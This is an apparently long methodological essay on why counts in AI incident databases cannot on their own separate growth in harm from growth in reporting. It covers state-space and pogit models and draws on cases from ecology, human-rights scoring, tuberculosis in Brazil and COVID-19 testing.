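A reporting rate can vary without distorting the trend if it fluctuates around a constant average. Suppose 200 events happen every quarter and the reporting rate fluctuates between 12% and 18%, with an average of 15%. The expected recorded count then fluctuates between 24 and 36, and averaging over several quarters gives a nearly flat line at 30. If the reporting rate instead rises steadily from 10% to 20%, the expected count rises from 20 to 40, and averaging neighbouring quarters does not remove the increase.

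The difference also appears in growth rates. Between period 1 and period T, changes in reporting add this much to the average growth of the expected log count:

(log p_T − log p_1) / (T − 1)

If the reporting rate happens to be 12% in the first quarter of a series and 18% in the last, the recorded count grows by an extra 50% when those quarters are adjacent, but by only an extra 2% a quarter when they are 20 quarters apart. A longer series therefore reduces the effect of noise on estimated growth. But if the reporting rate drifts upward by 5% a quarter, the recorded count grows by an extra 5% a quarter however long the series is.

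Analysts can also look for random noise in the counts, because it tends to make successive changes go in opposite directions. An unusually high count, for example, makes growth into that period look too fast and growth out of it look too slow. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025), a paper on animal populations, notes that such errors inflate the variance of estimated growth but leave the average growth rate unbiased. Slow drift in reporting doesn't produce these reversals, so it looks like real growth.

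Many ecological models are designed to handle noisy counts. In the basic version that Auger-Méthé and colleagues present, the gap between the true population and the count is uncorrelated over time, apart from a constant bias. A survey that finds half the birds every year underestimates the population but still gives the right trend. For an AI incident database, the people collecting reports, the places they look and the definition of an incident keep changing, so p_t needs its own random walk.

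### Process noise and observation noise

Even with constant reporting, a state-space model has to separate two sources of random variation. *Process noise* is random change in the hidden quantity, here the harm rate. *Observation noise* is random error in the counts. If recorded incidents jump by 30% in one quarter, a model with high process noise treats much of the jump as a real rise in harm, while a model with high observation noise smooths most of it away.

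Observation noise makes the counts zigzag, which distinguishes it from real changes in the harm rate. Suppose the log of the harm rate follows a random walk with steps of variance a² (process noise), and each log count has an independent error of variance b² (observation noise). The change from one log count to the next has variance a² + 2b², and successive changes have covariance −b². If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, successive changes have a correlation of −0.04 / 0.09, or −0.44. The correlation would be 0 with no observation noise and −0.5 with no process noise.

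This correlation is hard to estimate from a short series. With twelve yearly changes, the estimate would range from about −0.9 to 0 by chance alone, which is consistent with either extreme. The AIID's yearly series has only 14 values, from 2012 to 2025. Quarterly or monthly counts give more points, but each point includes fewer incidents and varies more by chance.

Longer series can also give bad estimates. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) used a simple model to simulate 200 series of 100 observations at each of seven levels of process noise, from a tenth of the measurement error to ten times as much. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the estimated states was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameter values. The share fell to 5.0% when they fixed the measurement error at its true value. Series of 500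 observations still gave some bad estimates.

The problems were worst when measurement error exceeded process noise, which is when ecologists most need a state-space model. They were milder, but still present, when the hidden quantity followed a random walk, as the harm rate does here.

The same team found this problem in real data on 15 polar bears. They wanted to separate each bear's own movement from the drift of the sea ice, which satellites measure with large errors. For three bears, the model estimated almost no error in the ice data, although nothing suggested that their ice was easier to measure. Those bears also had some of the highest estimates of voluntary travel. In an incident database, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a noisy series as an exact record and report every random spike as a surge in harm.

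Bayesian methods do not remove the difficulty and can make it harder to detect. When the team refitted their simulated data with Bayesian software, the estimates were still biased, even though most posterior distributions had a single peak away from zero, the value that would have signaled a problem.

In a Poisson count model, the mean determines the amount of chance variation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it separately. With 30 expected records, for example, the standard deviation is √30, about 18% of the mean. This helps in much the same way as fixing the measurement error in the simulations, but only if the recorded counts follow a Poisson distribution.

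Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, later proved that unlimited data would determine both the process noise and the observation noise in the simple model, so the usual failures to estimate them come from having too little data. The proof assumes the two are independent. If they can be correlated, even an endless series is not enough. They give the example of bad weather that both slows a population's growth and makes the animals harder to see. Similarly, a popular new AI model could cause more harm and attract more reporters in the same month. The proof also assumes a linear model of a series that fluctuates around a stable level, which does not describe AI incidents.

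One remedy is to observe the same state more than once. Auger-Méthé and colleagues note in their guide that repeated counts can help far more than a longer series, and cite a suggestion that some managers survey a population twice every second year instead of once a year. But the repeated counts must have independent errors, and bad weather can affect two surveys done in the same week. Two incident databases that rely on the same newspapers also share errors.

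### Several harm types and databases

A single series for all AI harms hides the shift from one kind of harm to another. Separate models for each kind avoid this but leave some with only a few records. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. Each group has its own parameters, and the model assumes that they come from a shared distribution. For harm type g, the drift in the harm rate might follow

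δ_g ~ Normal(δ̄, τ²)

where δ̄ is the average drift across harm types and τ is how much they differ. The data inform both. Reporting rates can have the same structure, with p_{g,j,t} for harm type g in database j.

The shared distribution pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, an effect called partial pooling. If a harm type's own records suggest a growth rate with standard error s, then its pooled estimate is approximately

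w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose log growth averages 0.30 a year across harm types, or 35%, and τ is 0.10. A common harm with an estimate of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.05 has a weight w of 0.8, so its pooled estimate is 0.46, or 58% growth a year. A rare harm with an estimate of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.30 has a weight of only 0.1, so its pooled estimate is 0.35. Pooling lowers the rare harm's estimated growth from 123% a year to 42%, because an estimate based on a handful of records could easily be that high by chance.

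Pooling can also reduce the number of parameters. Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe a study of European dippers, a river bird, that gave each bird its own probabilities of survival and capture. This added only two parameters, one for the spread of each probability across birds. For the polar bears, the team that ran the simulations suggested a stronger form of pooling, with a single measurement error for all 15 bears.

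Partial pooling assumes that the groups are similar enough for data on one to improve the estimates for the others. If autonomous agents began to cause harm at a much higher rate than older systems, partial pooling would at first pull the estimate for agents towards the average and understate the change. An analyst can reduce this risk by pooling only related harms or by allowing for outlying groups.

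Pooling also cannot remove an error that all the groups share. If journalists become more interested in every kind of AI failure, all the recorded series rise together, and averaging them gives a more precise estimate of growth with the same bias.

Adding databases works differently from adding harm types, since two databases may record the same events. Fisheries scientists combine commercial catches and research surveys by giving each source its own observation equation for one hidden fish stock. An analyst could similarly give the AIID and AIM separate reporting rates, but would first have to apply a single definition of an event to both databases, and would also have to account for events that appear in both.

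### Clustered harms and wrong records

The *negative binomial* distribution allows for harms that cluster more than Poisson counts do. With mean μ, its variance is

μ + μ² / θ

where a smaller θ means more clustering. If the mean is 30 and θ is 10, the standard deviation is 11, twice the Poisson value. Stoner and colleagues show that when true counts are negative binomial, recorded counts are too, with mean μp and the same θ.

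With clustering, the recorded and unrecorded counts are no longer independent, because a bad quarter raises both. The earlier example had 200 expected events and a 15% reporting rate. If θ is 10 and the database holds 45 incidents instead of the expected 30, the mean number of unrecorded events rises from 170 to about 234, whereas it stayed at 170 under the Poisson model.

The negative binomial has two drawbacks. The analyst has to estimate θ, so the amount of noise is again unknown. The distribution also assumes that events reach the database independently, even when the harms themselves are clustered. If one investigative article brings in 20 old cases at once, the cluster comes from the reporting, and no value of θ will be right for the true events.

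Wrong inclusions, with expected number f_t, also belong in the model, although Stoner and colleagues leave them out and treat each recorded count as a lower bound on the true count. If wrong records are Poisson and independent of the rest, the total is again Poisson:

y_t ~ Poisson(E_t λ_t p_t + f_t)

Suppose an analyst checks 100 randomly chosen records and finds that 10 do not qualify. If the analyst initially treated every error share as equally likely, there is now a 95% posterior probability that the true share is between roughly 6% and 17%. The model can include this uncertainty in its estimate of harm. A single check covers only the period it samples, and the error share may change when editors or software change.

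### Estimating the hidden series

The joint posterior of all the unknowns is proportional to the product of the probability of the recorded counts given the two rates, the probability of the steps in both random walks, and the priors for the parameters and starting values. Five years of monthly data on ten harm types involve 1,200 hidden values (60 harm rates and 60 reporting rates for each type), and no formula gives the posterior directly.

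An analyst can estimate the harm rate in a given month in two ways. *Filtering* uses only the data up to that month, as an agency would when issuing a current estimate. *Smoothing* uses the whole series, so records from 2026 can improve the estimate for 2025. Smoothed estimates are usually less uncertain and suit a study of past trends.

For linear models with normal errors, the Kalman filter calculates filtered estimates exactly. In each period, it predicts the state, then corrects the prediction by an amount that depends on how noisy the new observation is. Small counts and reporting rates between 0 and 1 don't fit the Kalman filter's assumptions. A *particle filter* can handle them by simulating thousands of possible histories, dropping those that match the observations poorly and duplicating those that match well.

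Bayesian analysts more often use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which explores the posterior through a long series of random moves. In the basic form, the computer starts with a value for each unknown and proposes a change. It moves to the new set of values if that set has a higher posterior probability, and moves half the time if the new set is half as probable as the old one. After enough moves, the computer has visited each region of possible values in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The middle 95% of the values visited for a harm rate gives its 95% interval.

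The true counts N_t slow this process down. Suppose y_t is 30 and the computer has reached an N_t of 200. The reporting rate must then stay near 15%, which in turn keeps N_t near 200. To reach an equally plausible combination, such as 400 events and a rate of 7.5%, the computer has to change both values in many small steps.

Thinning removes N_t from the calculation, leaving the single equation y_t ~ Poisson(E_t λ_t p_t). The computer simulates the unrecorded events afterwards, for each set of rates it has sampled. Stoner and colleagues report that this form is much more efficient. Removing N_t also leaves only continuous unknowns, so the computer can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which cannot sample whole numbers. This method is faster and uses the slope of the posterior to choose larger moves.

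The harm and reporting rates can still trade off against each other, so long runs may be necessary. For their tuberculosis data from Brazil, Stoner and colleagues ran four chains of 800,000 steps and discarded the first half of each. They started the chains from different values and checked that the resulting distributions were similar. Such agreement suggests that the chains have converged to the posterior, but it isn't evidence that the model is correct.

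### What model checks can detect

Before using any counts, the analyst can run a *prior predictive check*, which draws parameters from their priors and simulates data from them. This often exposes priors that only seem harmless. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for the log-odds of reporting gives about a 65% probability to reporting rates below 1% or above 99%, even though it looks vague. Stoner and colleagues used simulated totals to choose a prior under which more than a million tuberculosis cases would be unlikely.

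In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst repeats the simulation after fitting the model and compares the simulated databases with the real one on features such as the average, the variance or the largest monthly count. If the real monthly counts vary much more than the simulated ones, the model may need a negative binomial distribution. These checks are lenient because they use the same data to fit and test the model. A stricter test is to fit the model to the earlier part of the series and compare its predictions with the later counts.

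All of these checks compare the model with recorded counts, which depend on the product E_t λ_t p_t. A model that doubles every harm rate and halves every reporting rate predicts the same records, past and future. Auger-Méthé and colleagues warn in their guide that passing a validation step does not make a model true. For the tuberculosis data, the model's 95% intervals contained about 99.6% of the recorded counts, but this could not test its estimate of the unrecorded cases.

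The priors can almost entirely determine how the model divides growth in recorded incidents between harm and reporting. The AIID's published growth from 2024 to 2025 was 55%. Suppose that exposure was constant, chance variation was negligible and neither rate had any drift. If the analyst expects the log harm rate to change by about 0.2 a year and the log reporting rate by about 0.1, the model divides the growth in proportion to the squares of those numbers, four to one, and estimates that harm rose by 42% and reporting by 9%. If the analyst swaps the two expectations, the model fits the recorded counts equally well but estimates that harm rose by 9% and reporting by 42%.

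A more flexible curve for either rate would not separate the two. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2012), in *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data*, found a subtle identification problem in models that, like pogit, multiply a logistic function by an exponential one, even though the mathematical form of the model can sometimes seem to separate the rates. Dvorzak and Wagner (2016), in *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data*, used validation data to separate the two processes and included a method for selecting the model's variables.

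## Why recorded counts alone cannot separate harm from reporting

A state-space model gives harm and reporting separate histories, and the software will produce an estimate of each. Recorded counts, however, contain information only about the two combined. The argument has four steps:

1. The distribution of the recorded count in a period depends on exposure, the harm rate and the reporting rate only through their product, E_t λ_t p_t. For Poisson counts this follows from thinning.
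2. The counts affect a Bayesian estimate only through the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed counts under each possible set of rates.
3. If an analyst multiplies the harm rate in each period by any positive number c_t and divides the reporting rate by the same number, the product stays the same. The new rates are possible as long as p_t / c_t is no greater than 1.
4. Every history of harm therefore has rivals with exactly the same likelihood, and no set of recorded counts can favour one over another.

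Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Recorded counts identify only the product of the harm rate and the reporting rate, not each rate separately. More months of data don't help, because each month adds one count and two unknown rates. Ten years of monthly counts give 120 numbers for 240 unknowns, even if the analyst knows the exposure. Splitting the counts by country or type of harm doesn't help either, because every new series has its own two rates.

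Stoner and colleagues conclude that the data in their tuberculosis model cannot determine both the average number of cases and the average reporting rate unless some of the counts are complete. In *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out that a reporting rate of 100% is always one possible explanation of the counts. The AIID's counts therefore cannot rule out that it misses nothing, however implausible that is.

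### Three readings of the rise from 233 to 362

The AIID's published counts, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, show how much rival explanations of the increase can differ. Suppose that these are the expected counts, so none of the increase is due to chance, and that exposure did not change. Suppose also that the database recorded 10% of events in 2024, an invented figure.

| Reading | Reporting rate, 2024 | Reporting rate, 2025 | Expected events, 2024 | Expected events, 2025 | Change in harm |
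|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reporting | 10% | 10% | 2,330 | 3,620 | +55% |
| Constant harm | 10% | 15.5% | 2,330 | 2,330 | 0% |
| Doubled reporting | 10% | 20% | 2,330 | 1,810 | −22% |

Each row gives 233 expected records for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Starting from a reporting rate of 1% would multiply the expected number of events by ten but leave the last column unchanged. The counts therefore do not determine the number of harms or the direction of the trend.

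### How the priors divide the growth

The priors determine how a Bayesian model divides growth between harm and reporting, and for simple random walks the split can be calculated exactly. The log of the expected recorded count changes by s = log 362 − log 233, or 0.44. With exposure fixed, s = a + b, where a is the change in the log harm rate and b is the change in the log reporting rate.

Suppose both rates follow independent random walks without drift, so that a has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ_λ², and b has one with mean 0 and variance σ_p². The earlier model used the log-odds of reporting, but when p_t is small, a change in the log-odds is almost the same as a change in log p_t. Since b must equal s − a, the posterior for a is proportional to

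exp(−a² / 2σ_λ²) × exp(−(s − a)² / 2σ_p²)

This is largest where a / σ_λ² = (s − a) / σ_p². Solving for a gives

a = s × σ_λ² / (σ_λ² + σ_p²)

The posterior is normal, so this is also its mean. The fraction is the share of the growth attributed to harm, and it does not depend on the data. With equal variances the share is one half, and the 55% rise in records becomes a rise of about 25% in harm and 25% in reporting. If σ_p is twice σ_λ, the share falls to one fifth, which gives the 9% rise in harm in the previous section's example.

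A vague prior isn't neutral either. If σ_λ is 10 and σ_p is 0.3, the model attributes 99.9% of the growth to harm, only because the analyst chose a vaguer prior for harm than for reporting. Stoner and colleagues mention that a 2017 model of tuberculosis in Ethiopia, by Shaweno and colleagues, used vague priors for both averages although none of the data were known to be complete.

The posterior variance of a is σ_λ²σ_p² / (σ_λ² + σ_p²), which also doesn't depend on the counts. If σ_λ and σ_p are both 0.3, the 95% interval for the change in harm runs from an 18% fall to an 89% rise. More records could not narrow this interval, because the calculation already treats the expected counts as known. A longer series makes the total change in harm less certain, because uncertainty accumulates each year. After ten yearly changes, the 95% interval for the total growth factor runs from the estimate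 divided by 3.7 to the estimate multiplied by 3.7.

Even a long series of counts identifies only the sum of the two variances. If yearly changes in the log expected count have a standard deviation of about 0.42, then σ_λ and σ_p could both be 0.3, and the share credited to harm would be 50%. If σ_λ were 0.4 and σ_p were 0.14, the sum would be about the same, but the share would be 89%. Swapping those two values would make it 11%.

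Steady growth in recorded incidents can be especially misleading. The model in the previous section includes a drift, δ, in the harm rate but none in the reporting rate. If recorded incidents grow by an average of 30% a year, that model will eventually estimate that harm per use grows by 30% a year, assuming constant exposure and no trend in the effort proxy. The interval will narrow with every year of data, making the estimate appear better supported. But if the analyst moves the drift to the reporting equation, the model fits equally well while reporting is low, and the estimated 30% growth is in reporting instead. If both equations have a drift, the priors on the two drifts determine how the growth is divided between harm and reporting.

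### Smooth changes and the 100% limit

Some analysts may try to separate the harm rate from the reporting rate by assuming that one of them changes slowly. Suppose recorded incidents stay near 20 a month for a year, then jump to 40 and remain there. An analyst who assumes that harm changes only gradually will attribute the jump to reporting, and one who assumes the same of reporting will attribute it to harm. Both assumptions are reasonable in some cases, since either a new search program or the launch of a faulty product can double the records overnight. Choosing between them requires evidence other than the counts. For example, learning that the database automated its searches that week would be a good reason to attribute the jump to reporting.

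Brennan and colleagues tested several such assumptions on 100 simulated datasets, using flexible curves for both rates. Without restrictions, the model fitted the recorded counts well, but its estimates of the underlying rates were poor. The estimates improved when they restricted reporting to between 20% and 80%, pulled it towards 50%, or specified which way the curves bend. The pull towards 50% helped most because it gave the most specific information about the reporting rate. All the versions fitted the recorded counts about equally well, so an analyst who didn't know the true rates could not have used the fit to choose between them.

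A database cannot record more than 100% of events, which rules out some explanations of the rise from 233 to 362. Better reporting can explain the whole rise only if the database recorded no more than 64% of events in 2024. If it recorded 80%, harm must have risen by at least 24%. This limit is useful when records are nearly complete, but at the 10% in the table, reporting could still rise tenfold. An analyst also needs outside evidence to know that reporting is high.

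### The shape of the equations

Pogit models seem to offer a better way to separate harm from reporting. With a few explanatory variables instead of random walks, they can have far fewer unknowns than there are counts. They model the harm rate as an exponential function of its variables and the reporting rate as a logistic function, so the two curves have different shapes.

Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, showed that this is not enough. When the same variables appear in both equations, every pogit model has a mirror image with exactly the same likelihood. If o is the odds of reporting, p / (1 − p), then

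λ × p = (λ × o) × (1 − p)

The right-hand side is also a pogit model, since λ × o is still an exponential function of the variables and 1 − p is still a logistic one. The two models can give opposite accounts of reporting:

| Model | Year | Expected events | Reporting rate | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Original | 2 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Mirror image | 1 | 250 | 80% | 200 |
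| Mirror image | 2 | 667 | 60% | 400 |

Recorded incidents can double because the reporting rate doubles while harm stays constant, or because harm rises by 167% while the reporting rate falls by a quarter. An analyst can choose between these explanations if they know whether one of the variables in the model raises or lowers reporting. Knowing one coefficient in the harm equation also helps, for example that a certain variable has no effect on harm.

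That knowledge can be enough in theory but too little in practice. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva reanalysed a textbook example with 1,962 German men, in which job offers are the true events and accepted offers are the recorded ones. The model had a unique best solution because it assumed that being single affects whether a man accepts an offer but not how many he gets. But the estimated effect of being single on acceptance was weak, and two nearly opposite sets of estimates fitted almost equally well, with the data only 1.25 times as probable under the better set. In one set, education slightly reduced the number of offers and greatly increased acceptance, while in the other it greatly increased offers and reduced acceptance.

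A search that starts near one solution may never find the other, so Papadopoulos and Santos Silva recommend starting a second search from the mirror image of the first result. The same precaution makes sense for MCMC, where several chains can give matching results only because they all started near the same solution.

The logistic shape is also least informative when reporting is low, because the curve is then nearly exponential. If the reporting rate is 1% and its log-odds rise by 0.5, the rate grows by a factor of 1.64, compared with 1.65 for an exponential curve. When a database misses most harms, the analyst therefore has almost no departure from exponential growth to use in separating reporting from harm. The real reporting rate may not follow a logistic curve anyway.

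Clustering might also help separate harm from reporting. Suppose the variance of the true count is always 1 + κ times its mean, where κ measures clustering. The variance of the recorded count is then 1 + κp times its mean, so the ratio of variance to mean rises as reporting becomes more complete. With a κ of 10, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 when reporting rises from 10% to 20%. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva note that such a model can be identified only through an assumption about the variance, which makes the estimates less robust. In an incident database, one editor's search for old cases could raise the ratio without changing the average reporting rate. The more common negative binomial model, with a constant θ, has the same mirror-image solutions as the Poisson version.

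The same problem affects measures other than incident counts. In 2012, Papadopoulos and Santos Silva extended their result to other non-negative quantities, using medical spending as the example. A similar model of money lost to AI-enabled fraud would have the same weakness.

### Variables that belong to one equation

An analyst can also look for variables that affect only harm or only reporting. For example, if the number of technology journalists affects reporting but not harm, then a change in recorded incidents that follows a change in that number is evidence about reporting. This identifies only the effect of that variable, so it misses changes in reporting that have other causes.

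Even when each variable is correctly assigned to harm or reporting, its estimated effect can be very uncertain. Brennan and colleagues simulated datasets of 50 observations in which one variable affected harm and an independent one affected reporting, and they gave the model the correct assignment. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each of a wide range of effects on reporting. The 95% interval always included zero, so the results did not show whether the variable raised or lowered reporting. Estimation was difficult because the observations averaged fewer than two true events each. More data would have helped in this case, because the correct assignment made the effects identifiable.

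Stoner and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they simulated counts for 100 regions with a typical reporting rate of 50%. They gave the model a prior centred on about 65% and an imperfect proxy for the variable that affected reporting, and the posterior moved towards the true value. So the data can partly correct a mistaken prior when the equations are right and each variable is in the correct part of the model. The team describes this as an idealised setting.

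In another simulation, Stoner and colleagues gave the model a prior correctly centred on a 50% reporting rate. The model estimated the true counts very well when the explanatory variables were in the right equations. When the team swapped them, it did worse than a model with no explanatory variables. They suggest omitting a variable if there is substantial doubt about which equation it belongs in.

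For AI incidents, it will often be unclear whether a variable affects harm, reporting, or both. A growing number of chatbot users means more opportunities for harm, but also more people who can notice a failure. A major model release can change both how often AI fails and how closely journalists watch it. New York's RAISE Act may make developers more careful while also requiring them to report what goes wrong. Putting any of these variables in only one equation would decide in advance whether its effect counts as a change in harm or in reporting. Putting all of them in both equations would bring back the mirror-image solution, which fits the recorded counts equally well.

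Brennan and colleagues also tested the method on health data for which they knew the true totals. They used hospital admissions as the recorded counts and tried to estimate all medical visits, including those that didn't lead to admission. The method worked well for diabetes care, where their model scored 749 on a measure of fit (lower is better), compared with 450 for a model that had the complete data and 37,400 for one that ignored the missing visits.

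But the team had looked at the true rates when choosing the equations, and had pulled the average share of admissions towards its true value of 1%. For injuries from violence, they instead used a general pull towards 50%. The estimated injury rate was still better than one that ignored the missing cases, but the intervals for the share admitted covered almost everything from 0 to 100%.

An *anchor* is outside evidence that determines the reporting rate, or its change, in at least some periods or groups. The true average of 1% was an anchor for the diabetes model. For AI incidents, anchors would have to come from sources such as audits, surveys or complete counts of a particular harm.

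### What the counts can predict

Recorded counts identify the product E_t λ_t p_t, so they can support forecasts of future counts in the database. A January 2026 forecast used Poisson regression, with a change in the growth rate around 2021, and projected that the AIID's yearly number of recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times as high by 2030. The forecasters tested the method by predicting the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier years. The method did not beat a simple average every year, but it did much better than the average in 2024, when recorded incidents surged.

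This is a fair test of a forecast of records, since anyone can later look up the count, but it doesn't test a forecast of harm. The forecasters warned that they had not measured all AI harms. Their range implies that total harm will be 2 to 3.7 times as high if the reporting rate triples by 2030, and 12 to 22 times as high if it halves.

The forecasters also recommended that policy target the three categories with the fastest projected growth: malicious use, misinformation and system safety failures. Comparing growth across categories requires weaker assumptions than estimating the trend in each, because a change in reporting cancels out if it affects them all in the same proportion. If records of deepfake fraud triple while records of biased hiring double, fraud has risen 50% relative to biased hiring, provided that both reporting rates changed by the same factor. But journalists could become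 more interested in deepfakes without paying any more attention to hiring software.

### A dispute over human rights

Political scientists have argued over a similar problem in data on torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings by governments. Researchers base several widely used scores for these abuses on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The average scores hardly changed over 35 years.

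Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that governments' behaviour improved while human rights reports became stricter. Monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. For example, the State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. The country received the worst torture score in both years, but the 2001 score may have been based on much more complete information.

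Fariss's model estimates a hidden level of respect for human rights, θ, for each country and year. Each data series has thresholds that determine how bad a country's record must be to receive a given score. The probability of the worst score in year t is

F(α_t − βθ)

where F is the logistic function, α_t is the threshold and β is the strength of the link between the series and θ. If θ rises by 0.5 in every country and α_t rises by 0.5 × β, the probability stays the same. Better behaviour under stricter monitoring therefore produces the same scores as unchanged behaviour under unchanged monitoring. If the thresholds of every series could move freely each year, the scores would still help to rank countries within a year but could not identify the global trend.

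The model therefore has to hold some thresholds constant. In Fariss's 2014 article, the thresholds can change each year for series based on the annual reports, but not for series that record events such as genocide, mass killing and political executions. Fariss argues that the event series provide a stable baseline because researchers update them when new evidence appears and because extreme violence is easier to identify than torture. With this baseline, the model's estimates show that human rights improved.

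In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) tested which data produced the improving trend. They replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and obtained the same improvement. When they allowed all the indicators to have a similar effect on the estimates, the improvement disappeared. In the online appendix, they also extended the model to 2050, again using random numbers for lesser violations. The estimates improved strongly if mass killings repeated their pattern from 2001 to 2010, but not if they repeated their pattern from 1981 to 1990.

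The result with random numbers is what the equations should produce. A series whose thresholds can move freely has little influence on the global trend, so replacing it with noise changes little. The test shows that the improvement comes from the data on mass killings, but not that the improvement is false. For scores based on the reports to influence the trend, the alternative model must assume that a given score meant roughly the same in 1981 as in 2010.

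Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that Cingranelli and Filippov had focused on how academics convert reports into scores, while the changing standard concerns how monitors write the reports. In the *Supplementary Appendix*, Fariss also denies giving mass killings extra weight, because the model treats the β of every series the same way and only the thresholds differ. This is correct, but the thresholds are enough to determine which series drive the trend. The appendix describes an updated model that also holds the thresholds constant for political imprisonment and one measure of torture. The average imprisonment score improved over the period, so mass killings are no longer the only possible source of the trend.

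Cingranelli and Filippov also question whether mass killings and lesser abuses belong on the same scale. A government might stop massacring its opponents but continue to torture prisoners. Even with a perfect record of mass killings, a model with a single θ could treat the end of the massacres as a general improvement and the continued reports of torture as a result of stricter monitoring.

An analyst could misjudge the trend in AI harms by using deaths in robotaxi crashes as a baseline for all of them. Such deaths are hard to overlook, so their reporting rate may well be constant. Suppose recorded deaths stay flat while recorded voice-cloning scams double. If the analyst's model uses one harm rate for both and exposure is constant, it will attribute the extra recorded scams to better reporting, even if the number of scams really doubled. Giving scams their own harm rate avoids this error,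 but the deaths then provide no information about the trend in scams, so the analyst would need separate evidence of how many scams go unrecorded.

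## Audits, surveys and complete counts as evidence on the reporting rate

To estimate how many voice-cloning scams go unrecorded, an analyst has to look for scams outside the incident database. Researchers could ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims, or take a sample of court cases and check how many are in the database. Such evidence can constrain the estimate of the reporting rate, and the analyst can include it in a state-space model as a prior, a complete count or an extra set of observations.

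If earlier studies suggest that a database records about 10% of events, the analyst can use an informative prior on the log-odds of the reporting rate. The prior might be normal, with a mean of −2.2 (the log-odds of 10%) and a standard deviation that reflects how wrong the studies could be. A standard deviation of 0.6 gives a 95% range of 3% to 26% for the reporting rate.

The recorded count may be complete in some periods or places. The analyst then sets the reporting rate p_t to 1 and estimates the harm rate directly from the count. California's mandatory records of autonomous-vehicle collisions may be nearly complete. A complete count in one state helps estimate the harm rate in another only if the model assumes that the two rates are related.

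An audit can also have its own likelihood. Suppose an auditor finds n events without using the database, and k of them turn out to be in it. The model gains the equation

k ~ Binomial(n, p_t)

If 20 of 200 events are in the database, and the analyst initially treats all reporting rates as equally likely, the 95% interval for p_t is about 7% to 15%. A population survey estimates the number of events instead, so its equation is

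survey estimate ~ Normal(E_t λ_t, s²)

where s is the survey's standard error. Both equations assume that the sample represents all events. Matching one incident database against another uses a similar calculation, but neither database is a random sample.

### Tuberculosis in Brazil

Stoner and colleagues used an informative prior to estimate how many tuberculosis cases Brazil's national register missed. They had the recorded cases for 557 regions in each year from 2012 to 2014. No region had a count known to be complete, so they relied on World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that Brazil detected 91% of cases in 2012 (95% interval 78% to 100%), 84% in 2013 (73% to 99%) and 87% in 2014 (75% to 100%).

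The team converted these figures into a normal prior for the log-odds of the average reporting rate, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.4. The mean corresponds to a rate of 88%, with a 95% range of 77–94%. They then raised the standard deviation to 0.6, which widened the range to 70–96%, because their simulations had shown the danger of an overconfident prior.

In the simulations, the team varied the prior's mean and standard deviation and checked how often the model's 95% intervals contained the true counts. The intervals failed when the prior was narrow and far from the truth. With a standard deviation of 0.4, they began to fail when the prior's mean was about 0.5 from the true log-odds. For Brazil, that would mean a true average reporting rate of 82% or 92% instead of 88%.

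In the model, the reporting rate varied with treatment timeliness, the share of patients who start treatment within a day. The team used this as a proxy for how well a region funds its surveillance programme. Regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment that quickly had about two-thirds the reporting rate of regions where more than 90% did. The equation for true cases included population, unemployment, urbanisation, crowding in homes and the indigenous share of the population. The register may have missed tens of thousands of cases a year. That estimate depends heavily on the WHO prior, while the regional differences depend on the data and on the decision to put timeliness in the reporting equation.

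In another simulation, the team gave the model complete counts for some regions. Adding more complete counts reduced the error in the estimated true counts by more than narrowing the prior did. A narrow prior restricts only the average reporting rate, and it makes the estimates worse if it is wrong. A complete count removes the uncertainty about its own region and helps the team estimate how factors such as unemployment affect harm, which improves the estimates for other regions.

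AI incident databases are a harder case than Brazil's tuberculosis register, which was nearly complete. When reporting is between 70% and 96%, the true count is between 1.04 and 1.44 times the recorded count. With the same standard deviation of 0.6 around a reporting rate of 10%, the true count could be 4 to 30 times the recorded count. Brazil also had an outside estimate for every year. The model allows for population growth but not for changes in the risk of tuberculosis, so the study did not test whether a prior of this kind can recover a trend.

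### Random testing for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, confirmed cases in the United States rose partly because more people could get tested. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* (Irons and Raftery, 2021) uses random-sample testing to estimate the true number of infections. In its model, the hidden state is the number of infected people, and the daily contact rate follows a random walk.

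The model links infections to deaths. If ν_k is the number of new infections on day k and τ_s is the probability that a fatal infection causes death after s days, then the expected number of deaths on day t is

IFR × Σ ν_k τ_{t−k}

where the sum covers all days up to t and IFR is the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. Deaths alone cannot determine the number of infections. A thousand deaths could come from 100,000 infections with a fatality rate of 1% or from 200,000 with a rate of 0.5%. To separate these, Irons and Raftery used random samples from two states:

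| State and dates in 2020 | Test | Sample size | Estimated share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, April 25–29 | Current infection | 3,605 | 1.74% |
| Indiana, April 25–29 | Antibodies | 3,518 | 1.09% |
| Ohio, July 9–28 | Current infection | 727 | 0.9% |
| Ohio, July 9–28 | Antibodies | 667 | 1.3% |

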